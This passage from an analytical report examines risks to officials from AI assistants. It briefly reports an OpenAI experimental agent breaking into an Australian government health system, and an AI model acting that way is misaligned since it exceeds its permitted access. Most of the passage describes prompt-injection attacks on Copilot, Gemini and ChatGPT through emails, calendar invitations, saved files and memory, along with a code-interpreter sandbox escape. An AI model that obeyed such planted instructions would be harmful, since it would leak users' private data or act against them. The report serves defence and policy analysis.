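Another ReLeak chain worked similarly, using Copilot's code interpreter, which lets the model write and run short programs, for example to add up a column of figures. Microsoft runs these programs in a sandbox, and its documentation promised that no network traffic could enter or leave it. Cato's researchers got around the restriction, and the program sent private data straight to an outside server. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) had described another sandbox escape that August, which started from a malicious document.

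Of the three ReLeak flaws, this one had a published severity score when Cato's report came out. Antipov gives the score as 8.6 out of 10 on the standard CVSS scale, up from a first assessment of 7.4. Custom agents that organisations build with Microsoft's tools can use the same code interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

A customer could not easily have discovered this weakness. An official's security adviser would reasonably have concluded from the documentation that code run by Copilot was fully isolated, and would have had to attack the product herself to learn otherwise.

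### Through a saved file or a link

The remaining ReLeak chain used Copilot's ability to create documents. Copilot put a link containing private data into a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file, then saved the file to the user's OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft's systems followed the link when they processed the stored file in the background, so the user didn't need to open the file. In Cato's tests, the request reached the researchers' server one to eight minutes after the chat ended, as Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) also reports.

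This delay makes the attack hard to trace to its cause. Suppose the deputy minister asks Copilot to turn her notes into a Word document, reads its reply and closes the window. Even a careful check of the reply would find no leak, because the data doesn't leave until a few minutes later, when she may be on the phone.

Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Microsoft closed the code-interpreter route on 17 September, the saved-file route on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. Microsoft made these fixes on its own servers and again told customers in its advisory that they didn't need to act.

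In August 2026, Varonis published CoSnitch, an attack on Microsoft's general chatbot, Copilot. When the victim clicked a link, Copilot immediately ran the attacker's instructions. In the basic version, the attacker could get only what the victim had shared with Copilot in their conversations. If she had also connected other accounts, the instructions could reach addresses and passwords in her Gmail, files in Google Drive and events in her calendar, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. She would have allowed that access on a consent screen, perhaps months earlier.

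Varonis also found a way to make the attack last. Copilot stores facts and preferences about its user in a memory that carries over between conversations. If the victim asked Copilot to summarise a malicious web page, instructions on the page could end up in that memory. An official who suspected a break-in would probably start by changing her password, but the instructions would remain, even if she also switched to a new device.

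The researchers found these flaws largely by talking to Copilot. Each refusal included a reason, which helped them work out how its defenses operated. Varonis reported the flaws to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed them around mid-August 2026. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had abused them.

### Attacks that arrive as a calendar invitation

An invitation can carry an attacker's instructions just as an email can, and it may appear in the calendar before the recipient has answered it. In September 2025 the software engineer Eito Miyamura posted a demonstration using ChatGPT connected to a Gmail account and a calendar. The attacker sent an invitation containing instructions. When the user asked ChatGPT to help her prepare for the day, it read the invitation, searched her private email and sent what it found to the attacker. She didn't have to accept the invitation for this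 to work, but she did have to approve ChatGPT's use of the connected accounts. Miyamura said that people get tired of approval requests and click through them. At the time, OpenAI offered this kind of connection only in a developer mode.

A month earlier, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) had published *Invitation Is All You Need!*, a much broader study of Google's Gemini. They showed 14 attacks on the Gemini website, the Gemini phone app and Google Assistant. They put their instructions in places that people barely think of as text, such as the title of a calendar event, the subject of an email or the name of a shared document. They tested the attacks only on their own accounts and in one author's flat.

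Gemini's design explains how a calendar invitation could open a window in a user's home. One model, the coordinator, plans how to meet the user's request and assigns parts of the job to specialised agents for the calendar, email, files or home devices. When the user asks what is on this week, the calendar agent returns the events, and their titles enter the context that the coordinator uses to plan its next step. An instruction in a title can therefore lead the coordinator to call another agent, such as the one for home devices, which can open the window even though the calendar agent cannot.

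The attacks fell into five classes. In the simplest, the planted text changed what Gemini said for the rest of the conversation, so that it insulted the user or recommended a fraudulent investment. The second class wrote to Gemini's long-term memory, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already shown to be possible. In the third, Gemini misused the tool it was already using and deleted events from the calendar it had just read. In the fourth, the attack spread from one agent to another, which let the researchers open windows, switch off lights and turn on a boiler. The fifth worked only on Android phones, where Gemini could start other apps. The researchers used it to stream video of the user over Zoom, find the user's location through the browser and send out the subject lines of emails.

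Several attacks did nothing until the user typed an everyday reply. By then the user had read a normal-looking list of appointments and had little reason to connect what happened next with an invitation.

The attacks didn't always work. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which reviews this and other cases, notes that the planted text takes effect when the user asks about events, but that this "isn't guaranteed". If an attempt fails, the attacker may be able to try again with a second invitation.

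The lethal trifecta doesn't cover most of these attacks. An attacker can make an assistant delete an appointment or put a false statement in a summary even if the assistant has no way of sending data out. An office that blocked every such route would protect its correspondence, but the deputy minister could still miss her meeting with the ambassador because the assistant had deleted it from her calendar.

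### How the Gemini researchers rated the danger

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, using a scoring method they adapted from a standard for the cybersecurity of cars. This often-quoted figure is not the share of attacks that succeeded or of users at risk.

Each threat gets an impact rating and a likelihood rating. The impact rating reflects the worst of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, physical or psychological, and privacy-related. The likelihood rating is based on the average of six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. The scores cover the equipment needed, the expertise needed, how often an opportunity arises, what the attacker has to know, how long the attack takes to prepare, and what the user has to do. An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely".

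Take an attacker with a laptop (3), no special training (3), the chance to write at any time (3), only the victim's email address to go on (2) and less than a day's preparation (3). The attack starts when the user asks an ordinary question about her calendar (2). The average is:

(3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 ≈ 2.67

That makes the attack "very likely", and the overall risk rating then depends on how serious the harm is. A deleted meeting is rated as minor harm, which makes the risk medium. Stolen calendar entries are rated as severe harm, which makes the risk very high. Stolen emails or live video are rated as critical harm, which makes the risk critical too.

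The method measures how easy an attack is to mount, but it is a poor guide to whether anybody will try it or how often the model will comply. Because the method averages six scores, one real obstacle makes little difference. If the same attack needed extensive help from the user, that score would drop from 2 to 0, but the average would fall only to 2.33 and the theft of emails would still rate as very high.

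Some of the impact ratings look too low for an official. The researchers had private users in mind, and treated a deleted meeting as minor because the user can easily put it back. A meeting is harder to restore when the other party is a foreign delegation with one free hour. They rated learning which town or neighbourhood someone is in as moderate, but for a minister who has received threats, it could be the worst outcome on the list.

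Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to deal with them. Google added confirmation steps for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to catch injected instructions. The researchers then lowered their ratings to between very low and medium. On their scale, an attack with critical impact rates medium or lower only if its likelihood score is below 1.2. If the possible harm stayed the same, they must have judged that Google's changes had made easy attacks difficult.

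That judgment depends on how well the changes hold up against new attacks. Google tested them internally by rerunning the original attacks along with many variations. This is better than checking only the published examples, but Google was evaluating its own changes, and the variations were based on attacks it already knew.

Google thanked the researchers and described their findings as "theoretical scenarios" involving misused tools and possible leaks, according to the full reply that Nassi, Cohen and Yair reproduce on their website. The researchers had run and filmed all 14 attacks on Google's live products, so the findings were theoretical only in the sense that no one outside the research had suffered such an attack.

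### The attacks side by side

| Attack and date published | Product | What the user had to do | Within reach | Fix and known use by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask an ordinary question | Anything Copilot had retrieved from mail, files and chats | Fixed May 2025; no known use |
| *Invitation Is All You Need!*, August 2025 | Google Gemini and Google Assistant | Ask about events, email or files, and in some cases reply | Email subjects, calendar, location, video, home devices | New defenses in place before publication |
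| ShadowLeak, September 2025 | ChatGPT Deep Research with Gmail | Ask for research in the mailbox | Gmail messages | Fixed August 2025 |
| ChatGPT calendar demonstration, September 2025 | ChatGPT with Gmail and a calendar | Ask about the day and approve access | Gmail messages | Developer mode only, with manual approval |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot search | Click a link | Email, stored files, one-time codes | Patch available by mid-June 2026 |
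| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Microsoft Copilot | Click a link, or have a web page summarised | Chats, and any connected Gmail, Drive or calendar | Fixed mid-August 2026; no known use |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask an ordinary question | Private data the user was allowed to see | Fixed September and November 2026; no known use |

### How much weight the demonstrations can bear

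Many of these findings come from companies that benefit commercially from catchy names and frightening headlines. Cato, Varonis and Radware all sell security products, and Cato's include tools to protect AI agents. But Microsoft gave EchoLeak, CoSnitch and the ReLeak flaws official vulnerability numbers and changed its products to remove them, which it would have had no reason to do if the flaws weren't real. The commercial interest is more likely to affect which flaws get attention and how alarming the descriptions sound.

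A demonstration shows only that an attack can work. The researchers choose the mailbox, the question and the moment, and they can keep trying until they succeed. A real attacker doesn't know what the official will ask or what else her assistant will retrieve, and he may not learn that his email failed.

The absence of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because victims can't be expected to notice these attacks. In EchoLeak, the victim would have seen at most a broken image, and the assistant's answer didn't mention the email responsible. In the saved-file attack, Microsoft's own servers sent the data after the conversation had ended. Providers are better placed than their customers to search for signs of abuse, but the value of "no evidence of exploitation" depends on how thoroughly someone looked, which the public statements don't describe.

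Fixing a flaw before publication protects people only from attackers who would learn about it from the news. EchoLeak stayed open for about four months after Aim Labs reported it, and CoSnitch for about eight. Microsoft closed the last ReLeak route between 12 and 16 weeks after Cato reported it. During those periods, an intelligence service that had found the same flaw could have used it, and officials had no warning that would have led them to disconnect their accounts.

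The strongest evidence is that the attacks keep recurring. Microsoft repaired Copilot in May 2025, then had to repair flaws that let data out through Bing, saved files and the code interpreter. The fixes seem to have worked against the attacks they were meant for, so Microsoft's statement that customers needn't do anything was true of each flaw. But in every case the assistant still read outsiders' text alongside private data, and each new ability gave that data another possible way out. Faisal quotes the Cato team as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

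The same history could also mean that Copilot's defenses are improving. Both of Varonis's attacks on Copilot needed a click, so the simplest attacks may have become harder to find. Antipov reports that Cato's team found its three attack chains by directing AI agents that generated test cases, studied why Copilot had refused and adjusted the next attempt. That suggests Copilot's defenses took some effort to beat, but also that AI is reducing the work involved. A foreign intelligence service that ran the same kind of search would have no reason to tell Microsoft what it found.

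## Have spies or criminals used these attacks against officials?

Criminals have begun to hide instructions for AI assistants in real phishing emails, though it is unclear whether any have worked. Spies targeted officials' messages throughout 2026, but in the cases with public details they used old keys, deceptive messages and their own AI tools. No public report on those cases describes an attacker taking over the victim's own AI assistant.

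News reports tend to use "AI hacking" for both break-ins carried out with AI and attacks through an official's own AI assistant. The attacks that EchoLeak and ReLeak demonstrated are possible only if the official has an assistant, but a thief who uses AI to break in is a danger to every ministry, including those that have banned assistants.

### Thefts that needed no assistant

In July 2026 the EU's cyber defence unit told national governments that foreign states had tried to break into senior EU officials' messaging accounts. Politico obtained the unit's internal presentation, which listed "account takeover targeting high-ranking officials" among the year's top threats. Constantin (2026), in *The EU cannot send a classified file to itself securely*, calls this the first official acknowledgement of such attempts. The attackers used spearphishing, which means they wrote personal messages to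 get one particular official to click a link or open an attachment. The accounts were on Signal and WhatsApp, according to Euronews' *State actors tried to hack EU officials' messaging apps, cybersecurity body warns* (2026). Both apps encrypt messages in transit, but this doesn't protect them from someone who has taken over the account. The presentation also listed eight "significant incidents" at EU institutions so far that year, though Constantin doesn't link them to messaging accounts.

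This kind of theft could affect an assistant too. Balakrishnan gives his assistant orders over WhatsApp, so anyone who took over his account might be able to do the same. A list of approved senders wouldn't stop them, because the orders would come from an approved sender.

In another campaign, hackers compromised at least 284 inboxes, most of them Ukrainian, between September 2024 and March 2026, according to Greek Reporter's *Russian-Linked Hack Targets Greece's Top Military Body in Major European Cyberattack* (2026). Greek Reporter counts 27 at the Hellenic National Defence General Staff, Greece's top military body, including those of defence attachés in India and Bosnia. To Vima counts 28 and reports that the hackers set up automatic forwarding on two accounts. Greek military sources said the emails were not classified. Ctrl-Alt-Intel, the British and American research group that uncovered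 the campaign, blames Fancy Bear, a hacking group linked to the Russian state, but analysts at the security firms ESET and TrendAI were less sure.

Automatic forwarding is an ordinary mail feature that copies incoming messages to another address. It may be more useful to a spy than any of the attacks in the previous section. EchoLeak could extract a detail when the user happened to ask Copilot a question, while a forwarding rule keeps sending whole messages until someone notices it.

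### The Greek foreign ministry's email

On 30 November 2026, the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr reported that the newspaper Kathimerini had that day revealed cyberattacks on Greece's foreign and justice ministries. The next day, Ethnos's *Πώς έγινε η κυβερνοεπίθεση στο υπουργείο Εξωτερικών* (2026) reported that the attackers had apparently got into foreign ministry email. It based its account on a report by the American security firm CrowdStrike about a group that the firm calls Vapor Panda and links to the Chinese state.

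The attackers started with a directory that someone had exported from the organisation's mail server in 2022. It contained authentication keys, which the organisation had probably never replaced. The attackers used these keys to forge an administrator's access token, which let them open mailboxes. One user's sent messages included the settings for connecting to the internal network from outside. The attackers got into the network using these settings and another key, which their operator said came from emails leaked in May 2024.

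Old keys are a more urgent concern for officials than their AI assistants. The theft also shows how much harm ordinary email can cause years later, because people email each other passwords and settings and then forget about them.

iGuRu.gr's *VAPOR PANDA και ARTEX* (2026) cautions that the victim may not be the foreign ministry, because CrowdStrike names only "a Greek government entity". Michalis Bletsas, head of Greece's National Cybersecurity Authority, partly supports the link. He said the attack on the ministry appeared to come from a Chinese group known to specialists, according to ProtoThema's *Greek Foreign Ministry cyberattack linked to known Chinese hacker group* (2026). His authority said its teams had dealt with the attempts and protected the two ministries' critical systems, as HuffPost Greece's *Εθνική Αρχή Κυβερνοασφάλειας* (2026) reports. That is hard to reconcile with stolen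 email, unless the authority doesn't count the mailboxes among the critical systems.

### Attackers with AI tools of their own

Vapor Panda partly automated these steps. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes how the group used ARTEX with DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, and another commercial model. ARTEX is an open-source program that coordinates several AI agents. Its official purpose is penetration testing, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weak points.

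Starting on 17 October 2026, the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, in at least 14 countries within 11 days. In *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026), CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a human intruder typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. He said the attacks were new only in their speed and scale.

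It is less clear how many of the 200 the group broke into. Kapko's report gives about 140, but this includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attack succeeded. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026) says CrowdStrike confirmed activity following a break-in at nine organisations. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) says the victims included the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, and probably of a third, but noted in early November that no government or victim had confirmed any of this.

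*Governments of Canada and the U.K Become the Latest Targets* (Wright, 2026) reports that Canada's government announced on 30 November that over several weeks it had detected suspicious activity in its networks by "malicious cyber threat actors using AI-enabled tools". The government warned that it might take public websites offline while it installed security patches. That evening the foreign minister, Anita Anand, said that on 25 November officials had found evidence of a breach in a Global Affairs Canada website that handles export applications for firearms, nuclear technology and other controlled goods. Her department took the site down and restored it three days later. In Wright's account, neither statement mentions ministers' mail or an AI assistant that worked for the government.

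AI can also help after the theft. In September 2026 Antipov described the Chinese company Zhengzhou Zhirong Network Technology, known as ZRON, drawing on internal documents that The Wall Street Journal had investigated. ZRON offered potential customers material that it presented as coming from the government mail systems of several countries. The collection included:

- Russian diplomatic correspondence
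- papers on preparations for foreign leaders' visits to the Philippines
- minutes of a 2023 meeting in the Pakistani prime minister's office
- a letter, supposedly sent from the Vatican after Pope Francis died, with a Taiwanese delegation's flight details
- passport details and Pakistani visa application numbers of American officials

ZRON planned to have an AI model sort such documents, connect events chronologically and write intelligence reports. One employee suggested that the model also assess risks and draft recommendations, so that people would only have to upload the raw material. The documents don't identify the model. They also don't prove that ZRON stole every file itself or passed the collection to Chinese agencies, and specialists could not authenticate all of it.

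ZRON's system would help a thief in roughly the way the deputy foreign minister's assistant helps her prepare for Thursday's meeting, which makes stealing a whole mailbox more worthwhile. An intelligence service that once lacked the analysts to read ten years of fisheries correspondence could ask a model which concessions her government had considered. It would not need to trick her assistant into searching the mailbox, because it could search its own copy.

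### Hidden instructions in real phishing emails

The clearest sign that attackers have begun to target victims' assistants is a phishing campaign that Barracuda, an email security company, described on 7 October 2026. The campaign's emails carried one lure for the human reader and another for the assistant that summarises the reader's inbox. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. He gives no count of messages and mentions no case in which the instructions to the assistant worked.

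The sample email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge senders by their reputation. It had a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen login details or malicious software. If the recipient overlooked the email, the hidden instructions could make her assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent, prompting her to open it.

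These instructions required much less of the assistant than EchoLeak did. The assistant only had to write a misleading sentence in a summary, which even a read-only assistant can do. The trick works only if the official then makes a mistake, so it isn't a zero-click attack. But she may be less careful with an email that her assistant has marked as urgent.

Barracuda's other examples included an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task for changing a supplier's bank details. The firm Sublime Security saw something similar on 22 October. Trent's *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (2026) describes fraudsters who posed as the target companies' founders or chief executives and sent invoices for around $88,000, mostly to financial controllers. The emails also contained invisible instructions for AI agents that summarise mail or act on it.

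Both discoveries look like ordinary fraud with the technique added, and neither firm's findings point to espionage against a particular official. They show that the technique is being used outside the laboratory. Barracuda's much larger figure from July concerns a different problem. *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the company identified more than a million phishing emails with text meant to mislead AI-powered security software. That software decides whether to deliver an email, and fooling it doesn't give the sender control over the recipient's assistant.

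### What "no known exploitation" can show

A short calculation shows how far Microsoft's statement that it had no evidence of anyone using EchoLeak should reassure a ministry. Suppose that an official's security adviser starts with a probability *p* that someone used the flaw, and that the provider's search would detect such use with probability *d*. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that someone used it is:

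p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If the adviser's initial estimate is 20% and the search would catch nine cases in ten, a clean result should lower it to about 2%. If the search would catch one case in ten, her estimate should fall only to about 18%, so the provider's statement gives her almost no information. These figures are illustrative. Providers don't publish the share of cases their searches would catch, and they may not know it.

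The customer can't easily work it out either, because different parties each hold part of the evidence. The crafted email stays in the official's mailbox unless someone deletes it. Her ministry may have a record of web requests, but only those from its own computers. Only the provider could have her question, the items the assistant retrieved and the answer, but it may not have kept them, and audit logs can have gaps. The attacker's server has the stolen text.

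Even a careful provider mostly searches for attacks that use a reported flaw. It can look for emails resembling the researchers' example, but an intelligence service could have worded its email differently. Providers' reassuring statements also don't cover flaws that only the attacker knows about.

The thefts from 2026 suggest that *d* can be low even for ordinary intrusions, which usually leave more traces. Ctrl-Alt-Intel learned of the 284 compromised inboxes because the hackers had accidentally left their records open on the internet. By then the campaign had lasted about 18 months. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of Vapor Panda's agents from a server that the group had intermittently left exposed. According to Greek media cited by iGuRu.gr, CrowdStrike was also the private company that found the exposed files and alerted Athens. If the victims of these thefts found out only because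 the thieves were careless, the victim of a single well-written email might never find out.

The lack of evidence may simply reflect a lack of attacks. Hijacks can leave traces: Barracuda and Sublime Security found hidden instructions by examining emails, and a provider that learns of a new technique can search old mail for it. Programs can detect text hidden from human readers fairly easily, but they would have much more trouble telling an email in ordinary language, like EchoLeak's, from real correspondence. The attacks that come to light are therefore likely to be the cruder and more widely distributed ones, so fraud will probably be discovered before espionage.

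### Is ordinary phishing still cheaper?

A spy has good reasons not to hijack an official's AI assistant. He would have to find out whether the official uses one, which product it is and what it can reach, and the provider might fix the flaw before he could use it. An old key or a stolen password avoids these problems and can open the whole mailbox.

Simple deception also still works well enough for capable groups to keep using it. Since January 2025, Russian state hackers known as Midnight Blizzard have targeted European diplomats with wine-tasting invitations supposedly sent by a foreign ministry, according to research by the security firm Check Point, summarised by Cybersecurity Help. AI is making conventional break-ins even cheaper. Meyers told Kapko that spread over 200 targets, a campaign like Vapor Panda's "costs them very little". He was talking only about ordinary intrusions, so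 his remark doesn't show how they compare with hijacking an assistant, but it makes the conventional route look more attractive.

This argument is weaker for the officials with the best protection. If a ministry replaces old keys promptly and requires a physical security key to log in, a stolen password is much less useful. An email to the assistant bypasses the login, because the official has already logged in and given the assistant access, and it leaves no unusual login for the ministry to notice. Those advantages could justify weeks of work for a spy who wants one minister's negotiating position.

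The two methods can also help each other. An intruder who has stolen an official's password can ask her assistant to find useful messages, without needing hidden instructions. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports Barracuda research on how AI email assistants can speed up business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals exploit or imitate work accounts, often to redirect payments. A criminal who is already sending a phishing email can also add a hidden paragraph for the assistant with little extra effort. He loses little if most recipients don't have an assistant or if the assistant ignores the paragraph, because the email may still fool the recipient.

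## What if the attacker targets the company that runs the assistant?

An attacker who breaks into a company that holds an official's email, or the keys to it, doesn't need to trick the official's assistant. None of the following attacks depended on fooling a language model. In 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese state used one stolen Microsoft key to read the email of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. More recently, thieves have taken access tokens from two companies that offered AI tools, and someone published a connector that secretly copied the emails it sent.

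### Where an official's mail goes

When the deputy foreign minister asks for her Thursday brief, the connector copies items from her accounts to the model provider. Parts of those items may remain elsewhere long after she has read the brief.

| Place | What it holds | What a breach would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Mail host | The whole mailbox and calendar | Years of correspondence, whether or not she uses an assistant |
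| Connector maker | Access tokens, and sometimes messages in transit | Everything the tokens permit, possibly for many customers at once |
| Model provider | The context window for each request | Her questions, the items retrieved for them and the answers |
| Subcontractors | Whatever their job requires, such as hosting, transcription or error reports | Anything from a search term to a full copy of a request |
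| Stored conversations | Past requests and answers, often with quoted mail | What she was working on and what she wanted to know |
| Assistant memory | Facts and preferences kept between conversations | A short profile of her contacts, habits and current business |

Stored conversations may reveal more than an official's mail does. Suppose her mailbox contains an embassy's proposal, and she has asked the assistant how she could defend a smaller fishing quota in parliament. An attacker who reads that question learns what her government might accept, as well as what the embassy has proposed.

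One company can fill several of these roles, as Microsoft does when it hosts a ministry's mail and also runs Copilot. A start-up's assistant may involve one company for the mail, another for the model, a third for the connector and a fourth for the servers. If each has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year, and the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one among *n* companies is:

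1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

The chance that at least one company is breached is 2% with one company and about 7.8% with four. The 2% is only illustrative, and a large provider probably guards its servers better than a start-up does. But a ministry that relies on one company can lose everything in a single breach.

### The key that opened the State Department's mail

Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, accepts access tokens signed with a secret Microsoft key. Anyone who has the key can sign tokens for other people's accounts. Hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016.

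The fullest account of what the attackers did with the key is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, found that the key should have stopped working by then. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but delayed. The company replaced such keys by hand, and stopped replacing them after that process led to a major outage in 2021. No automatic alert warned anyone that an old key still worked.

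The key should also have opened only consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, but a flaw in how Exchange Online checked tokens let it open organisations' accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the hackers access to almost any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

They used it selectively, entering accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts in May and June 2023. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador Nicholas Burns, Congressman Don Bacon and Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's senior official for East Asia. The hackers could read some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The first compromised accounts the department found included those of staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing.

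These officials could not have prevented the theft. There was no suspicious link to avoid, and a stronger password would not have helped, because a forged token bypasses the login. Bacon thought Microsoft's email telling him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he changed it without using the link in the email. Other victims assumed their warnings were spam and ignored them.

Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations of how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. It soon realised it had found no crash dump containing the key, but didn't correct the statement until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Until then, customers had reason to believe that Microsoft knew how the hackers had got in. The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable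 and should never have occurred" and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

### How the State Department noticed

The State Department's security team, not Microsoft, detected the theft. On 15 June 2023 the team saw unusual access to the department's mail systems, and the next day a rule it had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", set off several alerts. The rule used MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. The team had worked out which applications normally accessed the department's mail and how they behaved, so that the software could flag anything different.

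The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal. The analysts investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day. Microsoft first assumed the hackers had stolen passwords or compromised some devices, and it took ten days to discover the forged tokens. After Microsoft invalidated the key, it almost immediately saw the hackers try phishing to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests they had lost their access.

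The department had the log only because it paid for a premium licence. Few if any of the other victims had one, and the Commerce Department did not. Microsoft first told Commerce that the hackers had got in on 21 June, but later records put the date at 6 June. Microsoft switched on the better logging for Commerce after the discovery, but could not supply records it had never collected. Buying the licence would not have been enough by itself, since the Board heard that few organisations studied this log in detail.

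AI assistants would make this kind of detection harder. The State Department's rule depended on knowing how each application normally behaved. A thief with an assistant's stolen token would look like an application the ministry had approved, and his activity would be harder to notice if the assistant legitimately opens hundreds of messages a day.

### What customers send to the provider

A ministry's secrets can also be in the provider's own mailboxes. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group behind the wine-tasting invitations, had broken into some of its corporate email accounts. The hackers took correspondence between US government agencies and Microsoft, according to *ED 24-02*, an emergency directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

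Some customers had emailed authentication details to Microsoft, and the group that stole these emails then ran a long campaign to gain further access, Federal News Network reports. In April, CISA (2024) ordered civilian agencies to review the stolen emails and reset any compromised credentials. A ministry that sends its AI provider a problem report with a screenshot of the faulty brief likewise leaves a copy of its information with the provider.

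### Tokens stolen from makers of AI tools

Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites, connects to those companies' other systems, including sales records and sometimes email. Intruders got into the development platform of Drift's maker, Salesloft, between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens for these connections, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

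The thieves used them from 8 to 18 August, mostly to copy data from Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support requests. Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves then searched the data for passwords and other keys. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

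Email was a small part of the Drift theft. On 9 August the thieves used tokens from Drift's email connector to read mail in what Google called a very small number of accounts. They could reach only accounts that someone had connected to Drift, so one official who connected it would not have exposed the whole ministry. The danger was much narrower than with Storm-0558's key, which worked even on the accounts of people who had never connected anything.

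Customers learned about the theft slowly. On 20 August Salesloft asked them to renew the connection between Drift and Salesforce, but gave no sign that anyone had already stolen the tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Salesloft also indicated that customers who didn't use Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, 19 days after the thieves had read the email, Google announced that this was wrong.

A 2026 case involved a product closer to an official's assistant. Context.ai, a small AI company, offered an "office suite" whose agents could act in users' other applications. In March it discovered an intruder on its servers. It informed one customer and shut the service down, according to its *Security Update* (2026), but learned only in April that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens. Trend Micro traces the break-in to password-stealing software that infected Context.ai around February.

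One of those tokens belonged to an employee of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but the employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings did not block this. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached settings in which customers had stored passwords and keys. Vercel closed the incident only in October.

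The same chain of events could happen at a foreign ministry that hasn't bought any AI product. If one diary secretary tries a free assistant with her ministry account and presses "allow", the start-up holds a credential that gives access to her mailbox and perhaps, through her account, to the deputy minister's calendar. The ministry can prevent this by blocking connections that its administrators haven't approved.

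The start-up may also be slow to notice that someone has stolen the key, and large companies can be slow to pass on bad news. OpenAI discovered in mid-August 2026 that one of its experimental agents had broken into an Australian government health statistics system, but didn't tell Australia until 10 September, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. The incident didn't involve mailboxes, but the delay of several weeks is a reason for a ministry to be able to cancel tokens itself, without waiting for the provider's advice.

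### A connector that copied outgoing mail

The maker of a connector can also be the attacker. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking assistants to other software, and developers share them in public libraries. In September 2025 the security company Koi found that one such connector, postmark-mcp, was secretly sending its developer a copy of every email that passed through it.

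The connector let an assistant send mail through Postmark, a commercial email service. Its developer published 15 harmless versions before version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied each message to an extra address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, confirms the change. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the connector, which used its name.

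The model had no way to detect the problem, because it called the connector to send a message and received confirmation that the message had been sent. A container would not have helped either, because the connector had permission to send mail. Someone could have found the line by reading the new version before installing it, but few users do this when updating a tool that has worked well for months.

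Koi, which sells a product that screens such packages, estimates that 300 organisations lost between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. This is guesswork based on the roughly 1,500 downloads a week that the library recorded. Koi assumed that a fifth of these led to real use and that each user sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The developer deleted the package from the library when Koi got in touch, but the copies already on users' computers kept running.

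### Employees of the provider

Some of a provider's employees already have access that an outsider would have to steal. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* describes how employees allegedly looked up private information about Twitter users and passed it to Saudi Arabia. A jury later found one of them guilty of spying, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*. The users whose data he accessed were critics of the kingdom. An AI provider's stored conversations would interest a foreign intelligence service at least as much as Twitter users' data.

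US prosecutors accuse an arrested OpenAI employee of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room (Uren, 2026, *OpenAI's Kazoo-Grade Spying Incident*). The company used the room to discuss its dealings with governments, among other things (Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*). The case has limited relevance here because the charge, which is unproven, concerns conversations in that room, not customers' chats or mailboxes.

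### Steering the assistant with a seller's own page

An outside seller whose offer an assistant reads can also turn the assistant to its own purposes without breaking into anything. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this provider-side injection, where "provider" means the seller, not the company that runs the model.

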